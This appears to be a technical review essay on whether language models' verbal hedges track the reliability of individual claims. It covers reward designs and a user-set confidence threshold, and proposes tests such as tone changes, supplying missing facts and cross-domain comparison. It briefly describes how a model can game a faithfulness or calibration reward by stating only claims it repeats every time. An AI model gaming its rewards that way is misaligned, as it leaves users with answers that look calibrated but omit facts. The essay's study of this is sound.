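Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite adds hedges to the answer, using a list of phrases that fit each sentence's confidence. It might rewrite "She was born in 1841", which has a confidence of 0.60, as "She was more likely than not born in 1841". A developer can change the hedging style later without retraining the model. People found the rewritten answers more helpful than those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning 95% of the time, and more natural 98% of the time. They liked the wording, but these ratings don't show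 that it helped them find errors.

RLMF is also less precise than CURE, because it gives each sentence a single confidence score, even if only one of the sentence's claims is doubtful. It counts an omission half as much as a contradiction, so the claim about the botanist's medal would get a confidence of 0.65, as it did under LUQ's formula. The model might then write "probably" about the medal, although only 30% of the answers support the claim.

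A reward for faithfulness has the same weakness as one for calibration, because a model can score well by writing only sentences it repeats every time it answers. The accuracy term helps prevent this. When the researchers removed it in an early version of the training, Llama's accuracy on PopQA fell from 39% to 27%. On such questions, the term also rewards coverage, since an answer is correct only if it contains the requested fact. A request for a biography has no single right answer, so to reward coverage, a developer would need a list of expected facts or a reward for each true claim.

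### Letting the user set the threshold

CURE fixes the penalty for a claim during training, but a curator checking a label may want only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true, while a casual reader may accept 50%. He et al. train one model to follow a confidence target that the user writes in the prompt. For a target of *p*, a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. On average, answering scores higher than declining only if the chance of being right is above *p*.

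An earlier attempt by Wu et al. failed because the model answered in much the same way whatever the target. He et al. trace the failure to a step in GRPO that divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers, four right and four wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the penalty is 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. After the division, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect.

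He and colleagues remove the division. The RLMF researchers had also removed it, which raised Llama's faithfulness score from 0.72 to 0.78 in one of their tests. But without the division, the very large penalties at high targets can dominate the training, so He and colleagues shrink all the rewards at high targets as training goes on, until a right answer earns 1 − *p* and a wrong one loses *p*. At a target of 60%, these are 0.4 and −0.6, the same as CURE's reward for each claim.

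With this change, the model did respond to the target. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions Qwen3-4B declined rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

The shortfall was much worse for obscure facts. The larger model, Qwen3-30B, almost never fell short of the target accuracy on the three mathematics tests, but on SimpleQA it fell short by an average of 37 percentage points across the ten targets from 0% to 90%. A user who asked for 90% certainty about a little-known botanist would have little reason to believe the answer was that reliable.

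He and colleagues tested only short answers, which the model could either give or withhold. For a long answer, a developer could apply the target to each claim and add hedging as a third option. With the illustrative values from the decision rule, stating only C1 and C2 earns 2.0 points, while the revised answer with three hedges earns 4.8. This kind of reward would encourage the model to keep doubtful claims and hedge them, but the developer would need a fact-checker to label every claim and realistic values for how much a hedged claim is worth to readers.

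## Testing whether hedges follow reliability or style

A model can earn a good reward for its hedges without learning which of its claims are doubtful. Suppose 35% of the birth years in an assistant's biographies are wrong, but only 3% of the occupations. If the model learns to write "I think" before every date, its hedges will fall on errors more often than randomly placed hedges would. But it will hedge a birth year it has seen thousands of times just as it hedges one it guessed, so a reader comparing two dates can't tell which is more likely to be wrong.

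An assistant can likewise add "please consult a doctor" to everything it writes about drugs, whether the dose it gives is well established or made up. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives this kind of hedging 2 points out of 5, and confidence in proportion to the evidence 4.

Confidence scores can also reflect a model's habits more than its reliability. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed writers' ages and rated their own confidence. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak, at 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100, so a score depended more on which model gave it than on whether the answer was correct.

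Six tests can help a developer tell habit from knowledge:

| Test | Result that suggests habit | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hedged and unhedged claims within one answer | Both groups contain the same share of errors | Yes for confidence scores, but tests of hedges mostly pool answers |
| Compare the hedges with a baseline that sees only the topic and type of claim | The baseline finds errors just as well | Only related tests on short questions |
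| Ask the same question about famous and obscure people | The hedges depend on the type of claim or on fame, not on what the model knows | Yes, with confidence ratings |
| Supply the missing fact | The hedge stays | Yes on logic puzzles, but not on long answers |
| Ask for a different tone | The hedges move to different claims | No, though one study changed the instructions |
| Move to a new subject or language | The same phrase comes with a different level of reliability | Yes, on short questions and puzzles |

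### Hedged and unhedged claims in one answer

The simplest test compares the error rate of an answer's hedged claims with that of its unhedged claims, then averages the difference over many answers. Pooling claims from different answers instead could, as with AUROC, give an assistant a good score just for hedging more on harder subjects.

Most evidence on hedges comes from pooled answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models without asking them to hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Discrimination was only 0.56, because the models left three-quarters of their wrong answers unhedged. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a steeper pattern for a system built on a Qwen model. The system's claims from memory were right 80% of the time with wording such as "I am confident", 42% with "likely"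 and 28% with "not sure". Either pattern could come from hedges tracking the reliability of individual answers, or from a habit of hedging on difficult subjects.

Even within one answer, some types of claim are more likely to be wrong than others. An assistant that hedges every date would pass this test if dates were wrong more often than occupations.

### A baseline that sees only the topic and type of claim

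To build a baseline for the botanist answer, a developer checks many biographies of other nineteenth-century scientists and calculates how often each type of claim is true. The baseline gives every claim the rate for its type, without using the botanist's name or the model's confidence. The baseline figures in this table are invented.

| | Claim | Model's confidence | Baseline for this type | True or false |
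|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | She was a botanist | 0.95 | 0.97 | True |
| C2 | Born in Scotland | 0.95 | 0.90 | True |
| C3 | Studied mosses | 0.90 | 0.90 | True |
| C4 | Published a flora | 0.90 | 0.85 | True |
| C5 | Taught in Edinburgh | 0.70 | 0.70 | True |
| C6 | Born in 1841 | 0.60 | 0.65 | False |
| C7 | Wrote to Darwin | 0.45 | 0.55 | True |
| C8 | Won a medal in 1889 | 0.30 | 0.35 | False |

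The baseline has the same discrimination as the model, 0.92, and nearly the same Brier score, 0.110 against 0.108. With the original thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, both sets of figures lead the assistant to state the first four claims, hedge the next three and omit the medal. The model's good score on this answer is therefore no evidence that its figures reflect which of its claims about this particular botanist are weak.

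Asking about a second botanist could separate the two explanations. Suppose the model gives her birth year correctly in all twenty fresh answers but mentions her flora in only nine. An assistant that follows its own confidence would hedge the flora and state the year plainly, while one that hedges by type of claim would hedge the year and state the flora plainly.

With more biographies, the developer can compare claims of the same type. Suppose 100 biographies each give a birth year, the assistant hedges 40 of the 100 years, and 35 of the 100 are wrong.

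| How the assistant hedges | Errors among the 40 hedged years | Errors among the 60 unhedged years |
|---|---|---|
| By habit | 14 (35%) | 21 (35%) |
| By reliability | 25 (63%) | 10 (17%) |

To test all types of claim together, the developer can fit

log odds that a claim is true = *a* + *b* × (the baseline's log odds) + *c* × (1 if the assistant hedged the claim, 0 if not).

If the hedges add nothing to the baseline, *c* is about zero. For the birth years alone, the second row of the table gives *c* = ln(15/25) − ln(50/10), or about −2.1. The odds that a hedged year is right are therefore about one-eighth of the odds for an unhedged year.

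This test is still a proposal for long answers, but it can be roughly applied to short ones using results from Sadi and colleagues. Their models got 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones wrong. At these rates, hedging every specialist answer and no general ones would give a discrimination of about 0.62, better than the 0.56 for the models' own hedges. This rule would flag 57% of the errors and 34% of the right answers, while the models hedged 25% and 11%, respectively. The comparison slightly overstates the rule's advantage because many of the specialist questions came from a test designed to draw out false answers.

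In a related test, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025, *Generalized Correctness Models*) trained models to predict whether another model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Some predictors saw only the question, some also saw the chosen answer, and some saw the full response. Each addition improved the predictions, so the wording of a response carries information that the question lacks. But that wording included the whole explanation, and hedges may have contributed little.

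Xiao and colleagues also found that models predicted their own success no better than other models did. Given only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. This comparison is weak, because Llama got about 78% of the questions right and always predicting success would have been about as accurate. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) similarly found that models largely agree on what is hard in factual tasks, with no sign that any model was better at identifying its own particular weaknesses. If that is right, some apparent self-knowledge is just an estimate of which questions are hard for models in general.

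### Famous and obscure people

A developer can ask the assistant for the birth years of Darwin and the botanist. If it hedges both, it is probably hedging dates in general. If it hedges only the botanist's, the hedge may reflect that answer's low reliability, or the assistant may hedge every claim about obscure people. The developer can tell which by asking only about obscure people and comparing how often the assistant hedges facts it usually gets right with how often it hedges facts it usually gets wrong.

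*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with confidence ratings. Eight models answered questions about 100 subjects with many Wikipedia page views and 100 with few. They also saw a document that gave a false answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They typically gave a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the fact before seeing the document, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The ratings therefore depended mostly on the subject's fame and only slightly on the model's own reliability.

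GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with knowing the fact (0.21). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both correlations were about 0.39. The false documents may have affected all of these ratings, so an ordinary biography could give different results.

An assistant that hedges only on obscure subjects would also leave many errors unhedged. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was wrong on 95% of the least popular subjects and 48% of the most popular ones. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 45% to 3% as the options they chose became more popular, while their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

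### Supplying the missing fact

If the assistant hedges the botanist's birth year because it doesn't know the year, giving it a baptism record from 1847 should remove the hedge. The hedge on the letter to Darwin should stay, since the record is unrelated to the letter. If the assistant still writes "I think she was born in 1847" after receiving the record, it is probably hedging dates by habit. The developer should also try an irrelevant document, such as her sister's baptism record, in case the assistant drops its hedges whenever it receives a source.

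Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, ran a version of this test with logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it isn't in the black one, so it might be in the yellow one. Adding the clue that it isn't in the white case makes the yellow case certain. Qwen3-4B, a small model, always answered with certainty when the clues settled the answer. When they didn't, it hedged 86% of the time, excluding answers that only listed the possibilities or repeated the clues. Its hedging clearly depended on whether the prompt included the deciding clue, but the model didn't have to judge how well it remembered anything.

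Sadi and colleagues did the reverse by removing information. For example, they changed a question about Geronimo's tribe to mention only "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers, up from 22%, but that increase wasn't statistically significant. They hedged 16% of their right answers, up from 8%. These figures imply that models hedged about 14% of their answers to complete questions and 22% of their answers to incomplete ones. The missing information therefore had some effect, but the models still made most of their guesses without a hedge.

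### Whether hedges, abstention and scores share a cause

If hedges, abstention and numerical scores all came from one internal signal of uncertainty, a developer could test the easiest one and apply the result to the others. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for a shared signal in Qwen3-4B. They gave it 300 puzzles without a definite answer and 150 with one, and had it respond in words, with the option of "I don't know", or with a confidence score from 1 to 5.

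They then used transcoders, which break the activity in a model's layers into many signals called features. They selected the 20 features that most distinguished the uncertain puzzles and that pushed the model towards words such as "might". The last column of the table shows how many wrongly certain answers changed when they tripled the strength of these features.

| How the model expressed uncertainty | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected |
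|---|---|---|
| In words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| By answering "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| With a score below 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Switching the features off made the model stop hedging in every puzzle where it had hedged correctly, while switching off random features made almost no difference. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty didn't make the model hedge. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default, and that it hedges only when a small group of features overrides this.

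The results are good evidence that hedges and abstention share part of their cause in this model. The paper extends this conclusion to numerical scores, but correcting one error in 241 is very little support for that. The model had put 95% of its probability on a score of 5 in those cases, so any shared signal was too weak to change the score. The question may also have been ambiguous, because it asked how confident the model was about the answer, and a model that had worked out that nobody could tell where the stamp was might reasonably give itself a 5.

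The experiment doesn't show whether these features track reliability or just produce cautious wording. The researchers boosted them only in answers that were wrongly certain, where any extra hedge was an improvement, so features that made the model hedge everything would have passed too. In a separate test, they asked the model whether someone could do ordinary and strange things, such as eat soup from a bucket. Boosting the features made the model less certain about both, but the effect grew with the size of the boost only for the strange ones. This suggests that the features respond partly to content, but can also add doubt where none is needed.

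### Changing the tone

A user can ask for the botanist answer in a confident, neutral or cautious tone. The tone may change the number of hedges, but it should not change which claims are presented as more certain than others. If the confident version hedges only the medal, the cautious version should hedge the medal at least as strongly as the birth year. If the cautious version instead hedges only the mosses, the hedges follow the tone rather than the reliability of each claim.

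Changing the tone can also change which claims the model makes, so the developer should fix the list of claims and ask the model only to reword them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for numerical confidence. It keeps each answer the same and asks the model in one prompt how likely the answer is to be right and in another how likely it is to be wrong.

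The tone test is still a proposal. In the closest experiment, Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. The ranking of hedging phrases by the model's average confidence when using them stayed about as consistent across datasets as before, but those averages moved closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their standard deviation within a dataset fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. Similar prompts have raised models' faithfulness scores (cMFG), so a model can score higher on faithfulness while its choice of phrase is less informative. The experiment compared phrases but didn't check whether the same claims kept their hedges.

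### Moving to a new subject or language

When a model with reliable hedges moves to a harder subject, it should use phrases that express low confidence more often, and claims marked with a given phrase should be right as often as before. If claims marked "probably" are right 70% of the time in botany, they should also be right 70% of the time in law. A model that hedges by habit would use "probably" about as often as before, and the claims it marks that way would be right less often as its overall accuracy fell.

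Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. For each model and dataset, they defined a phrase's confidence as the share of correct answers among those containing it, then checked how well these shares predicted accuracy on new questions.

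| Measure | Average over seven models |
|---|---|
| Calibration error on new questions from the same dataset | 8.2 points |
| Calibration error on a different dataset | 17.7 points |
| Calibration error when the model stated a number | 16.6 points |
| Correlation between a phrase's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy, across datasets | 0.76 |
| Correlation between the rankings of phrases on different datasets | 0.21 |

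The low error within a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model placed its phrases at random, each phrase would have roughly the dataset's overall accuracy, both on the original questions and on new ones from the same source. On a different dataset, every phrase's accuracy would move with the model's overall accuracy, and the ranking of phrases would be random. The last two rows of the table are fairly close to that pattern. Phrases did differ in accuracy within each dataset, but some of that was noise from rare phrases. The standard deviation of their accuracies fell from 20% of the mean to 12% when Liu and colleagues counted only phrases that appeared at least 100 times. Encouragingly, more accurate models used phrases more consistently, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

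In May 2026, Liu and Cohan asked the same question about the model's intrinsic confidence, using newer models. They tested 13 models (three versions of Gemini, three of GPT-5, five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models) on 11 datasets, which included obscure facts, science exams and questions with no answer. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate confidence, they counted contradictions in 20 fresh answers and treated an unclear comparison as half a contradiction.

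Phrases again changed meaning between datasets. The correlations between their rankings on different datasets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Most fell when unhedged sentences were left out, but Qwen3-1.7B's stayed at about 0.78. The average confidence behind a phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.6 for eight of the 13 models. A reader who learns what "probably" means on easy questions would therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

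Confidence estimates can still rank answers well in a new subject even when the estimates themselves are too high or too low. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU and tested it on trivia. Its discrimination was 0.896, about the same as the 0.895 of a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 10.5 points instead of 2.3. Adjusting it with 5% of the trivia examples cut the error to 3.1 points, whereas a poor ranking would have been much harder to repair.

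Mazzaccara and colleagues translated their puzzles into Chinese and Italian. Qwen3-4B correctly expressed uncertainty in 64% of the open Chinese puzzles and 44% of the Italian ones, compared with 86% in English. Boosting the features they found in English raised the Chinese and Italian rates to 71% and 57%. The model therefore seems to have a signal for uncertainty that works across languages, but it doesn't use it equally in each. Some of the gap may also come from the model understanding Chinese and Italian less well.

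### When habit is useful

An obvious objection to these tests is that habitual hedging can be accurate. If an assistant gets a third of its dates wrong, hedging every date warns the reader of a real risk. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) showed that general cues can make confidence better calibrated. They adjusted six models' confidence on questions about films, songs and basketball players, using the popularity of the subject and the answer, and how often the two appeared together on Wikipedia. The average calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

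We can use the 100 birth years to check how far this reply holds. Under the decision rule's original values, stating every year plainly scores −5, because 65 are right and 35 are wrong. Hedging every year scores 25, and hedging only the 40 that the more reliable assistant chose scores 29. A habit of hedging every date therefore provides most of the benefit, if the reader only needs to know that dates are risky.

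If the assistant hedges every date, a reader who can check 40 of them has to choose at random and will find about 14 of the 35 errors. With the selective hedges, the same reader will find 25. Hedging by habit is good enough when the types of claim differ greatly in risk and the reader will treat all claims of one type alike, but not when the reader has to choose between two dates or two drug doses.

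A developer also has to measure the risk of error for the specific model in use. According to *Beyond Questions* (2026), the share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that were correct rose from 37% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 69% to 62%. Hedging more on obscure subjects would match DeepSeek's pattern of errors, but it would put GPT-5.4's extra hedges on its more reliable claims.

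When a type of claim is unreliable and the model can't tell which claims are correct, the assistant can say so once, as in "My dates for little-known scientists are often wrong." It can then keep "I think" for the dates it has specific reason to doubt.
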